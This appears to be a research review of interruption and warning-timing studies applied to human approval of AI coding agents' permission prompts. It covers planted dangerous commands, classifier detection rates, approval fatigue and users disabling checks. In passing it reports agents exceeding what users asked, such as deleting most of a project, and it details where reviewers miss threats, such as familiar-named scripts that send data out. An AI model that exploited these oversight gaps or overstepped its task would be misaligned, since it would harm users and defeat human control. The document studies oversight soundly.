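Two of the findings fit the memory-for-goals theory. People returned sooner to windows more than 75% visible than to windows less than 25% visible, perhaps because the visible ones acted as cues, though people may also have been more likely to leave a window uncovered if they meant to come back soon. Judging by their keystrokes, people also hurried to finish paragraphs just before they switched, as if preparing to resume.

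A permission prompt inside a code editor may avoid much of this delay because it doesn't take the programmer to an inbox full of other messages. An approval request sent by email or chat is more likely to lead the programmer to other tasks.

For *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) spent over 700 hours watching 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that served financial firms. They grouped each person's activities into "working spheres", or sets of actions with a common purpose, such as fixing a client's software. People spent about 11 minutes in a sphere before switching, and interruptions ended 57% of these stretches. The workers resumed 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. They worked in an average of 2.26 other spheres before returning to it.

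One employee told Mark and colleagues about forgetting what he had been testing and then testing it again. This resembles the repeated steps in the UNRAVEL experiments. The employees disliked interruptions that took them to a different sphere of work, but found those about their current work helpful. An agent's request about the file the reviewer is editing might likewise be less disruptive than one about an unrelated job.

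People can make up some of the lost time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people worked faster to compensate for interruptions but felt more stress. Zijlstra and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1999, after a study of office work in which the harm from interruptions was hard to detect. Trafton and Monk's review describes the same pattern within a simple copying task, where people were slow on the first step after an interruption but faster than usual on the next few. A company that measures only how quickly its programmers finish could therefore overlook the harm from frequent approval requests.

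The field studies are also old. *Can't Concentrate?*, a Columbia Magazine interview with Mark, cites findings that office workers switched tasks every two and a half minutes in 2004 and every 45 seconds in 2022. Absences of the length seen in 2005 may no longer be typical.

### Where the "23 minutes" comes from

Popular articles often claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which summarises a Forbes article, attributes to Mark the finding that it takes "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus". In a Gallup interview, she said that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and did about two other tasks first.

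In that interview, Mark describes following 36 people who worked in an average of about 12.2 spheres a day and switched between them every 10 minutes and 29 seconds on average. *Managing Currents of Work* (González and Mark, 2005) reports the same number of people and the same two averages, so the 23-minute figure probably comes from the same observations. Twenty-four of the 36 people worked at the company studied in *No Task Left Behind?*, which would explain why that paper's average of 25 minutes is so close to 23.

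The figure measures the time between leaving a piece of work and returning to it, most or all of which may have been spent on other work. If someone left a report to take a phone call, answered some email and came back 23 minutes later, the observers would have recorded 23 minutes even if the person resumed writing within four seconds of returning.

A few long absences also raise the average. Among the 24 people, the standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a typical absence was probably much shorter than 25 minutes. The average also leaves out work that people didn't resume that day.

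Multiplying 23 minutes by the number of permission prompts therefore makes no sense. By that calculation, twenty prompts would take up seven hours and 40 minutes of a programmer's time, nearly a whole working day. If the programmer answers each prompt and goes straight back to work, the resumption lags of a few seconds measured in the laboratory are a better guide to the time lost.

### What a reviewer has to remember

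The experiments above didn't ask anyone to approve an agent's actions, so applying their results to reviewers is an inference. When a request arrives, a reviewer needs to remember what they asked the agent to do and anything they know about its progress. After answering, they need to remember the task they were doing before the request.

Remembering the agent's task may be harder. A reviewer who assigned it 20 minutes ago and hasn't thought about it since will remember it only weakly, and will have no memory of steps the agent took unwatched. An approval request that shows only a command offers little help with either. Including the original instruction and the last few steps would help more, but would give the reviewer more to read.

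An incomplete memory could lead a reviewer to make a mistake confidently. Suppose a reviewer told an agent to delete old log files but keep those from the past month, and the agent asks to delete the whole log folder. If the reviewer remembers only the first half of the instruction, they will think the command is right. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* offers some support for this concern. Its results suggest that people who return to an interrupted decision recall only part of what they knew before and use that part to decide.

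The experiments suggest that the harness would disrupt the reviewer's own task less if it showed the prompt beside the work instead of on top of it, and gave a few seconds' warning while the reviewer could still type. After the reviewer answers, the harness could highlight the line they were editing. Given the results with the cursor and the red arrow, the highlight would have to be hard to miss.

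### Why a busy reviewer might answer quickly

According to the theory, a reviewer's own goal fades further the longer they spend on a request. In the earlier example, the activation of the programmer's renaming goal fell to 0.18 after 16 seconds on the prompt, but would have been 0.51 if they had answered after four. The findings of Monk and colleagues also suggest that careful review slows resumption, since it is longer and more demanding than a glance. A careful reviewer therefore loses the time spent reading and then probably takes longer to resume.

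The reviewer could keep their own goal in mind by rehearsing it while the prompt is open, but would then have less attention for the command. Trafton and Monk report that people rehearse mostly before they switch tasks and much less during the interruption. A short warning would let the reviewer rehearse before the command appears, which might improve both the review and the return to work.

People sometimes hurry for this reason. Some people Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed answered instant messages sooner than email, partly because they could reply quickly and switch back. Hodgetts and Jones describe students taking the logic question immediately to "get it out of the way". The faster answers Bailey and Konstan recorded in the middle of a task also fit this explanation.

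A fast answer can still be a careful one. Students in Hodgetts and Jones's study answered the logic questions faster when they had a pause first or chose when to switch to them, and they made no more mistakes. They may have been readier to switch. But almost all their answers were correct in every condition, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a small loss of care. If a harness records only response times, it will be hard to tell whether a reviewer was ready or in a hurry.

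## Security messages shown during and between tasks

In the first of two experiments in *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) scored whether people responded correctly to security warnings shown during and between other tasks. This matters because response times alone don't show whether a reviewer made the right decision. People accepted or rejected a list of permissions, which is much closer to answering an approval request than choosing a headline for a news story is. Jenkins and colleagues write that nobody had examined how interference affects the interrupting task, which seems to overlook McFarlane's work from 1999.

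### Two accounts of dual-task interference

Jenkins and colleagues draw on two accounts of why tasks interfere with each other. According to the capacity-sharing account, people divide a limited mental capacity among their tasks. According to the bottleneck account, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time. If remembering a half-finished change and judging a shell command need the same operation, a programmer has to delay one of them or do it badly. Someone who expects to return to the first task may also put less effort into the second.

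Both accounts predict that people will judge a message better after finishing a task than during it, because they no longer have to divide their capacity between the two and they switch once instead of going back and forth. That switch still takes some effort, so people might judge a message slightly worse just after a task than when they have had nothing else to do.

Brain-imaging researchers have found evidence for both accounts. If the problem is limited capacity, a simpler prompt should help, but if it is a bottleneck, people could misjudge even a simple prompt when it requires a mental operation that another task is already using. Jenkins and colleagues tested what the two accounts have in common and did not try to distinguish between them.

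### Judging warnings while remembering a code

In the first experiment, 24 people lay in a brain scanner and responded to warnings like those Chrome displays when someone installs a browser extension. Each warning listed the permissions the extension requested. Beforehand, the participants learned which permissions were malicious and repeated a quiz until they classified every one correctly. They had to reject any warning that listed a malicious permission and accept all the others.

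Each person answered 18 warnings in each of three conditions, which came in random order. In one, they studied a seven-digit code for five seconds, answered a warning while remembering it, and then picked the code from a list. In another, they remembered the code for a few seconds with no warning on the screen, picked it from the list, and then answered a warning. In the last, they answered warnings with no code to remember. In an example from Vance's slides, *What Does the Brain Tell Us about Usable Security?*, the code was 4382359 and the wrong choices differed from it by only one or two digits, so people had to remember it precisely.

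| When the warning appeared | Answers that broke the rule | Number out of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| While remembering the code | 22.92% | 99 |
| After picking out the code | 8.80% | 38 |
| With no code to remember | 7.41% | 32 |

Answering warnings during the memory task led to about one extra mistake per seven warnings. The other two conditions did not differ significantly, so waiting until the memory task ended removed nearly all the extra mistakes.

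The statistical tests treated the 432 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from only 24 people. This makes the results look more certain than they are, since a few people who struggled with the memory task could account for many of the mistakes. But the gap between conditions is wide, and it cannot be due to one group being more careful than another, because the same people took part in every condition.

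Impatience is also an unlikely explanation. Participants had about seven seconds for each warning in every condition, and the schedule was apparently fixed, so answering quickly would not have brought the code question any sooner. In practice, a reviewer can get back to work by clicking yes, so reviewers might make more mistakes than the participants did.

The error rate counts both malicious warnings that people accepted and harmless ones that they rejected. If half of the warnings were malicious, an error rate of 23% could mean that people misjudged 23% of each kind, or that they accepted 46% of the malicious warnings and made no mistakes with the harmless ones. The combined rate therefore shows that interruptions made people less accurate, but not how much their detection of malicious warnings fell.

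Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that they trained people more thoroughly than most companies would, and that few users see 54 similar warnings in an hour. Participants could answer by recalling a list they had just memorised, whereas a reviewer who gets a shell command has to recall the agent's task and work out what the command would do, which probably takes more mental capacity.

### What the brain scans add

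Jenkins and colleagues scanned participants using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They focused on the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and that people rely on to recall facts. The region was less active when participants answered a warning while remembering the code than when they only had to answer the warning. This fits the idea that remembering the code made it harder to recall which permissions were malicious.

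The researchers then compared each person's change in brain activity with the change in their error rate. People whose activity fell more tended to have a larger rise in errors. The change in activity accounted for 26.9% of the variation between people in the change in error rate when the comparison was with warnings alone, and 22.1% when it was with warnings after the code.

These estimates are rough because the sample was small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 2% to 58%. The estimates also don't show that lower activity caused the mistakes, since someone who put less effort into the warnings might have had both lower activity and more errors.

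The comparison with the "after" condition has another weakness. For that condition, the researchers measured brain activity while people remembered the code, before any warning appeared. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how people processed a warning once they had finished with the code. A more useful supplementary analysis showed that activity in this region during a warning just after the task was similar to activity when the warning was the only task.

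### Nine moments in a web browser

For the second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers and used a real message from Chrome for Windows that was important but not urgent. The Chrome Cleanup Tool checked whether malicious software had tampered with the computer and changed the browser's settings. If so, it showed a message asking the user for permission to remove the software and restore the settings.

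The researchers recruited 856 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each received a dollar for about six minutes of work, supposedly to help create an archive of online videos. Participants watched a 30-second commercial, went to a second website, described the commercial in at least 25 words and waited ten seconds while the site "processed" the description. To get paid, they then copied a confirmation code to another page. The software showed each participant a copy of the Chrome message at one of nine randomly assigned moments. The researchers did not tell participants in advance that they were studying responses to the message.

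They expected little interference at five of the moments and a lot at the other four.

| Moment when the message appeared | Expected interference | People who ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | Low | 22.11% (21 of 95) |
| Waiting for the site to process the video | Low | 24.47% (23 of 94) |
| After the video | Low | 43.75% (42 of 96) |
| On arriving at the first page | Low | 44.79% (43 of 96) |
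| On moving to the second website | Low | 46.32% (44 of 95) |
| While moving the cursor to close the page | High | 74.47% (70 of 94) |
| While typing the description | High | 77.89% (74 of 95) |
| During the video | High | 79.38% (77 of 97) |
| While transferring the confirmation code | High | 87.23% (82 of 94) |

People were significantly less likely to ignore the message at every low-interference moment than at any high-interference moment, after controlling for how long the message stayed on the screen. In a survey afterwards, people who had seen it at low-interference moments also agreed less with the statement that they had been busy doing other things.

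Among the low-interference moments, people ignored the message about half as often while waiting as they did after the video or when they reached a new page, and these differences were also significant. People looking at a blank page have nothing else to do, but after a video they may already be thinking about the next instruction. Some participants may also have thought the message was holding up the page and answered it so that it would load.

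In the "after" condition in the brain scanner, participants had a five-second break between answering the warning and seeing the next code, so they had no new task to hurry towards. The condition was therefore more like a wait than like moving to a new website, which might explain why participants did almost as well as people who had no other task. In ordinary work, one step often leads straight to the next, so a prompt that appears between steps may get less attention than the scanner result suggests.

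Jenkins and colleagues counted a person as ignoring the message if they clicked neither "Run Chrome Cleanup Tool" nor "Dismiss" before leaving the page. They counted a click on "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had suspected the message was malicious and dismissed it. This is sensible, but the count also includes anyone who dismissed the message without reading it. The table therefore shows how often people responded to the message, but not whether they made a good decision.

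A participant could also ignore a message without being careless. For example, someone copying the code that would get them paid might reasonably have finished that first. If they then closed the page, the message disappeared too.

The highest figure in the table describes 94 people copying a payment code, but it has since appeared without that context. BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), a press release from the researchers' university, says in its subtitle that nearly 90% of people ignore security messages that come at the wrong times. It also lists file uploads among the bad moments for a message, although waiting for the site to upload and process the video was one of the two best moments in the experiment. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) says that up to 87% of crucial security notifications go unheeded, probably generalizing from the same figure.

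According to BYU, the developers of the Chrome tool added better timing to their list of planned changes.

### Mouse movements as a sign of attention

Because a click on "Dismiss" could be either thoughtful or careless, Jenkins and colleagues also recorded mouse movements. Earlier research suggested that people who dismiss a message unread move the cursor quickly and almost straight to the button, while people who are reading tend to move it more slowly and less directly. Movements were slower and less direct at the low-interference moments, which the researchers took as a sign that people were thinking more about the message.

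This evidence could come only from the 380 people who responded, 303 of whom had seen the message at a low-interference moment and 77 at a high-interference one. The 77 were a minority of the people interrupted while busy, and their fast, direct movements suggest that many of them only wanted to dismiss the message. These movements are the experiment's best evidence on careless clicking, which is a greater danger with approval requests than ignoring them.

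The movements could have other causes, however. Someone who was already moving the mouse to close the page would probably reach the button faster than someone whose mouse was still, even if both had read the message. A slow, wandering path could come from confusion. The researchers did not test whether people who moved more slowly had understood the message better.

*Not Now* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed detecting interference by tracking the mouse or using a phone's motion and location sensors. A harness with a graphical prompt could record mouse movements as well as response times. Mouse tracking would not help in a terminal, where the reviewer answers by pressing a key.

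### Later experiments on messages people had to judge

No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment. The closest later test is *Press accept to update now* (Williams, Morgan and Joinson, 2017), which gave 87 students a series of nine-character codes to remember and write down. On nine of the 36 trials, a message about a software update appeared just before the student could start writing and, like a blocking approval request, stayed until the student accepted or declined it.

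Three of the messages looked genuine. Three imitated a genuine source but contained a spelling mistake and a wrong web address, and lacked a copyright symbol. The other three named no source at all. Afterwards, the students saw all nine again in a questionnaire, with no code to remember and as much time as they wanted. Turning the average numbers of acceptances into refusal rates gives these results:

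| Type of message | Refused during the memory task | Refused in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No named source | 44% | 73% |
| Imitation with errors | 37% | 45% |
| Genuine | 34% | 28% |

Only the change for messages with no named source was significant. The students did not refuse more of the genuine messages in the questionnaire, so they had become better at telling this type of suspicious message from a genuine one, not just more reluctant to accept any message. In signal detection theory, this looks like an increase in sensitivity and not just a stricter criterion.

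The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from timing. The questionnaire always came second, so the students had already seen every message. They also had to explain each choice, which could have made them more suspicious, and they were reporting what they would ordinarily do instead of deciding on the spot.

Even with unlimited time, the students accepted 55% of the imitations. Waiting for a quiet moment does little to help a reviewer who doesn't recognise the signs of a bad request. Students who said they knew more about scam techniques accepted fewer imitations in the questionnaire, but not significantly fewer during the memory task, so such knowledge may be of little use to a reviewer who is busy with another task.

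Suspicion may also have impaired students' memory. During the memory task, they spent about 5.5 seconds on genuine messages and 6.0 on messages with no named source, and they remembered slightly less of the code after the latter. The difference in memory was borderline, but it is consistent with the view that careful review makes it harder to return to one's own work.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, tested a similar idea with phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Using memory-for-goals theory, they treated spotting phishing as a goal that people can lose sight of while doing something else. In two online experiments, with nearly 1,000 participants in total according to Parker (2025) in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, people detected phishing less accurately when they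 had more to remember. This supports the main result from the brain scanner with a much larger sample, though Lu and colleagues varied how much people had to remember, not when the message arrived.

A short reminder that some messages might be phishing improved detection and reduced the harm from a heavy memory load. It helped more with emails that offered a reward than with emails that threatened a loss, perhaps because people were already wary of threats. Most approval requests offer progress on something the reviewer wants, so they may be more like the reward emails. A harness could add a similar reminder when the reviewer seems busy, although it might lose its effect if it appeared with every prompt.

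Annoyance, as well as memory, could affect how people respond to security messages. Indiana University describes an experiment in which 811 people played a game or read an article on their phones. A notification warned them that the app was trying to access confidential information and advised them to deny access. They had to click yes or no before they could continue. People who were more irritated than afraid were more likely to reject the advice. Every notification interrupted a task, so the experiment does not show whether notifications between tasks would have irritated people less, although the breakpoint experiments suggest they would.

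### Asking when the request makes sense

Another aspect of timing is whether a request matches what the user is trying to do. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) had 473 people use imitation phone apps that requested permissions. An app could ask for camera access as soon as it opened or wait until the user tried to take a picture. It could also explain why it needed access or give no explanation.

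Asking in context raised the odds that people would grant the permission by 48%, and giving an explanation raised them by 173%. People granted about 74% of requests that had neither and about 92% of requests that had both. Asking in context also made people feel better informed, but only when the app gave no explanation.

Elbitar and colleagues did not score whether people made the right choice, so a higher rate of granting could be good or bad, depending on whether the extra permissions were harmless. Feeling informed is also weak evidence that people read carefully. When the researchers asked what the explanations had said, only 49% of the answers were correct.

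An agent would find it harder to ask in context. When a camera app requests permission just after the user taps the camera button, the reason is obvious. When an agent asks to install a package, the reason depends on the agent's work, which the reviewer may not have been following. An explanation would probably matter more then, but it would take longer to read, and the reviewer would have to rely on the agent's account of its own reasons.

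### Letting people choose the moment or expect it

A harness could also let reviewers decide when to answer. Tan, Goode and Richardson (2021), in *Understanding negotiated anti-malware interruption effects on user decision quality in endpoint security*, compared pop-ups that 40 students had to answer at once with notifications they could open later. When the main task was complex, the students made better decisions on that task if they could postpone the interruption. They also felt less distracted. The pop-ups looked like messages from anti-virus software but contained arithmetic problems, so the experiment did not test how well people judge a security message they have postponed.

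An agent could also ask for approval at predictable times. In *Shielding working-memory representations from temporally predictable external interference*, Gresch, Boettcher and colleagues (2021) asked 54 people to remember the angles of two tilted bars for about three seconds. In some blocks of trials, they also had to respond to another bar that appeared during the delay. They remembered the original angles better when the interruption always came at the same point than when its timing varied. Predictable timing again helped the primary task, but over a much shorter period than the gaps between most approval requests.

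### From browser messages to approval requests

The browser experiment had the more realistic setting, but the scanner experiment is better evidence about approval requests because it measured whether decisions were correct. It suggests that a reviewer with something to remember will make more mistakes, even with time to answer and nothing to gain by hurrying. The number of extra mistakes depends on the work. Remembering a seven-digit code precisely enough to tell it from near-identical alternatives is a heavy load, and a programmer reading documentation may have much less to keep in mind.

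The 87% in the browser experiment does not measure careless approvals, because people could leave the Chrome message unanswered. If a reviewer ignores an agent's blocking request, the agent waits and the action doesn't happen. The danger comes from a reviewer who would rather ignore the request but clicks yes to make it go away. The experiment cannot show how many people would do this if forced to choose.

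Postponing the message did no harm in the browser experiment, since the clean-up could wait. Jenkins and colleagues recommend better timing only for messages that can safely wait, and warn that interference may do serious harm when a message cannot wait. An approval request for a routine edit may be able to wait. A request to stop a failing server before it corrupts more data cannot, so the reviewer will have to judge it in the middle of whatever they are doing.

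For requests that can wait a little, the best moments in the table suggest that a harness should look for times when the reviewer is idle, as well as the ends of tasks. Programmers often wait for tests to run or software to build. But the waits in the experiment lasted six and ten seconds, which is long enough to click a button about unwanted software but not to read an unfamiliar script. Reviewers whose tests finish while they are still reading have a reason to hurry, because they can return to their own work.

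A reviewer could instead set aside time for requests, which would make judging them the main task. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2022), who studied messages urging people to choose stronger passwords, expect people to engage closely by default with a message that is part of their main task. The people in the scanner who had only warnings to answer were in a similar position, but they still got 7.41% of them wrong, minutes after passing a quiz on the rule.

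## Permission prompts over a long coding session

The people in the brain scanner judged 54 warnings and knew that any of them might be malicious. In a coding session, someone who is mainly trying to get a program working can get several times as many permission prompts, nearly all harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how carefully people answer these prompts.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

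Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was measuring how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

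Only 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from those numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
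|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the detection rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person who answers prompts as these testers did would add very little as a second check.

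The test environment could have distorted the result in either direction. Testers may have guessed that nothing in a practice project could do real damage, and approved things they would refuse at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic has some evidence from real work, but it is weaker in other ways. An AI model reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

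Planting a single dangerous command per tester avoids measuring people who are already suspicious, since someone who has just caught one will look harder at the next. One bad command among many good ones is also closer to ordinary use than the brain-scanner experiment was. But each tester provides only one yes-or-no result, which can't show how an individual changes over a session.

The comparison covers only detection, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused or the classifier blocked harmless commands. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation on employees' real work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions, so it probably did not reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

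The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built 128 prompts around this kind of difficulty. The user's aim is clear in these prompts, but not how much the agent may change or how much risk it may take. For instance, a request to clean up old branches does not specify whether the agent may delete the copies that colleagues use.

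### What the fall from 17% to 5% could mean

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If it did, the early and late groups should have been alike on average, and the fall is good evidence that people become less careful as prompts accumulate. If the command instead appeared after a set amount of time, people who approve prompts in two seconds would be more likely to have already answered 50 than people who read each one. The late group would then contain more of these fast approvers, which would explain some of the fall.

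Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes either. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers probably saw the command before their fiftieth prompt. If the late group had 200 people, 5% would be ten refusals, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. If it had 40 people, 5% would be two refusals, and the interval would extend to 17%.

Even if the fall in detection from 17% to 5% is real, signal detection theory allows two explanations. Testers may have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, or they may have become more willing to approve any command. The missing refusal rate for harmless commands would distinguish the two. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on, when they detected 17% of dangerous ones. Their sensitivity, *d′*, would be about 0.93, which is poor. If they still refused 3% of harmless commands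 after 50 prompts, when they detected 5% of dangerous ones, *d′* would have dropped to 0.24, and they could hardly tell the two apart. If they refused only 0.5% of harmless commands by then, *d′* would still be 0.93, and they would be judging as well as before but approving more readily.

### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. In March 2026, Anthropic had put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. The much higher rejection rate for plans in the same product makes this more plausible, but there are at least four possible reasons for the difference.

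Plan approvals and command prompts reach the user at different moments. The agent can't start editing until the user responds to its plan, so the user may well be waiting for the plan. A command prompt can arrive while the user is busy with something else, which makes dual-task interference more likely.

A plan also describes what the agent intends in ordinary sentences that the user can compare with what they wanted. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Wang and colleagues rate this as the least informative presentation in their survey, and plans and side-by-side views of file changes as the most informative.

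Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, while a task usually has one plan, perhaps revised a few times.

Finally, plans may deserve refusal more often than individual commands, most of which are fine. According to Anthropic's current guide to permission modes, a user who doesn't accept a plan chooses to keep planning and tells the agent what to change. This is an ordinary part of drafting, and many of the rejected plans were presumably harmless but not quite what the user had in mind.

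This last explanation could account for the whole gap without any carelessness. For example, a user might reject 80% of the requests that deserve rejection and 2% of those that don't, for both plans and commands. If 47% of plans and 1.3% of commands deserved rejection, this user would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, the same rates as in the usage data.

Every tester saw a planted command that deserved refusal, and 86% approved it, so a lack of bad commands can't explain the testers' approvals. The rarity of bad commands may still matter by teaching people that checking is a waste of time.

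The number of prompts in a session can explain only part of the carelessness. Among testers who saw the dangerous command early, 83% approved it, compared with about 95% of those who saw it after 50 prompts. Even if the number of prompts caused the whole increase of 12 percentage points, it wouldn't explain why 83% approved the command early on. The cause could be an uninformative prompt, attention to the coding task, the low stakes of the test, or habits that testers had formed long before the study.

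Anthropic did not vary what testers were doing when the command appeared, so its data can't show whether that affected how carefully they reviewed it. It also did not plant a bad step in a plan. In interviews and a survey by Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Those accounts support both repetition and bad timing as causes of less careful review, but don't show how much each contributes.

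### When judging commands is the only task

For comparison, players of one browser game approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock, with no other work to do. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from the game. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

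| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package with a misspelled name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. Lack of knowledge therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason the testers clicked yes, although people who choose to play a security game probably know more than most. The two situations differ in nearly every other respect, because players expected threats, saw one in every three commands and lost points for missing them.

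The players' high detection rate also came with many false refusals. They blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time, and one to use a company's internal package server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A programmer who refused harmless commands that often would get little use out of an agent.

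Three of the threats in the game ran a familiar-looking script, such as one named "analyze", whose contents sent data to an outside server. The game displayed those contents just above the prompt, but players still missed these threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general type. The players, the time pressure and the share of threats were the same, so the familiar name probably made the difference. Asking at a quieter moment would help only if the reviewer used the time to read the script's contents.

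The evidence on repetition is less clear. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end of a run. According to scalex.dev, they may have been hurrying to fit in more commands before time ran out.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues measured how the brain responds when people see the same warning repeatedly (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 2020). Twenty-two people lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of computer screens for three seconds each. Twenty pictures showed security warnings and 20 showed ordinary software such as a word processor. Each of these 40 appeared six times, in random order, over about 15 minutes. Another 20 pictures of ordinary software appeared only once. For every picture, participants pressed a key to indicate whether it was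 common or uncommon in their experience.

Activity fell steadily from the first showing to the sixth in the brain's visual areas and in several areas towards the front. In a few areas, including one that researchers associate with fear and the anticipation of harm, warnings produced a stronger response than pictures of ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet. But the response to warnings in those areas weakened about as quickly as the response to ordinary software, so learning that warnings signal danger was not enough to prevent habituation.

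Two brain areas became more active with repetition. Both belong to the default mode network, which tends to be active when the mind wanders. Participants still answered at least 94% of the time throughout. Someone can keep pressing keys on schedule while paying less attention to the screen, so a timely answer shouldn't be taken as evidence of careful review.

General tiredness could have caused the same decline, so Kirwan and colleagues checked the pictures that appeared only once. Tiredness should have weakened the response to these too, but that response remained stronger than the response to the sixth showing of a repeated picture in every area but one, where the comparison with warnings showed no clear difference. Most of the decline was therefore specific to what people had already seen.

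This matters for approval requests because a break helps a tired reviewer, while a reviewer who has become used to a dialog may need one that looks different. The experiment can't show which part of a permission prompt people get used to, because it repeated identical pictures, whereas each prompt puts a new command inside the same frame. An unusual command should stand out if people respond to the command itself, but a dangerous one will look like the previous hundred if they respond to the frame. Kirwan and colleagues leave open a very similar question, whether getting used to harmless notifications makes people ignore security warnings.

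The participants also had no decisions to make, so the experiment measured their attention but not their mistakes. It compressed a process that usually takes days or weeks into 15 minutes.

Kirwan and colleagues cite earlier studies, using eye tracking, mouse movements and brain scans, in which attention to a warning fell after only two or three exposures. At that rate, people would be well habituated before their fiftieth prompt. If the testers in Anthropic's study had used similar tools before, this might help explain why even the early group did so badly. Other causes, such as tiredness or impatience, might then explain more of the later fall to 5%.

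### Users who turn the prompts off

Detection rates cover only the prompts that people see, and many users write rules that reduce the number of prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

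Sixty-two percent of users had at some point run the agent with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some idea of the consequences, drawing on 290 reports about 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are bug reports on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe harm that happened, 49 show how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. Among the reports on harm and attacks that gave enough detail to judge recovery, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully undo.

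The most common problem with user review was that users had switched to approving everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some products run commands in a sandbox and, when a command fails, ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. These repeated requests led users to disable the sandbox.

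An example from the same study shows how far an "always allow" option can reach. A user asked Codex to replace a word in a single file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code and included an option to stop being asked about that kind of editing command. A user who chose it to finish one small job would also waive review of many later edits, most of them to unrelated files.

Public reports can't show how often any of this happens. People rarely write about the time they approved everything and nothing went wrong, and they are more likely to post about losing a hard drive than a line of text. The reports suggest that approval fatigue causes harm in two ways. It makes people answer prompts carelessly, as in Anthropic's study, and it leads them to remove the prompts, which leaves no answers to measure.

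### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about every action could be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026) explores this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In it, a software guard scores each action for risk from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a person, who becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate.

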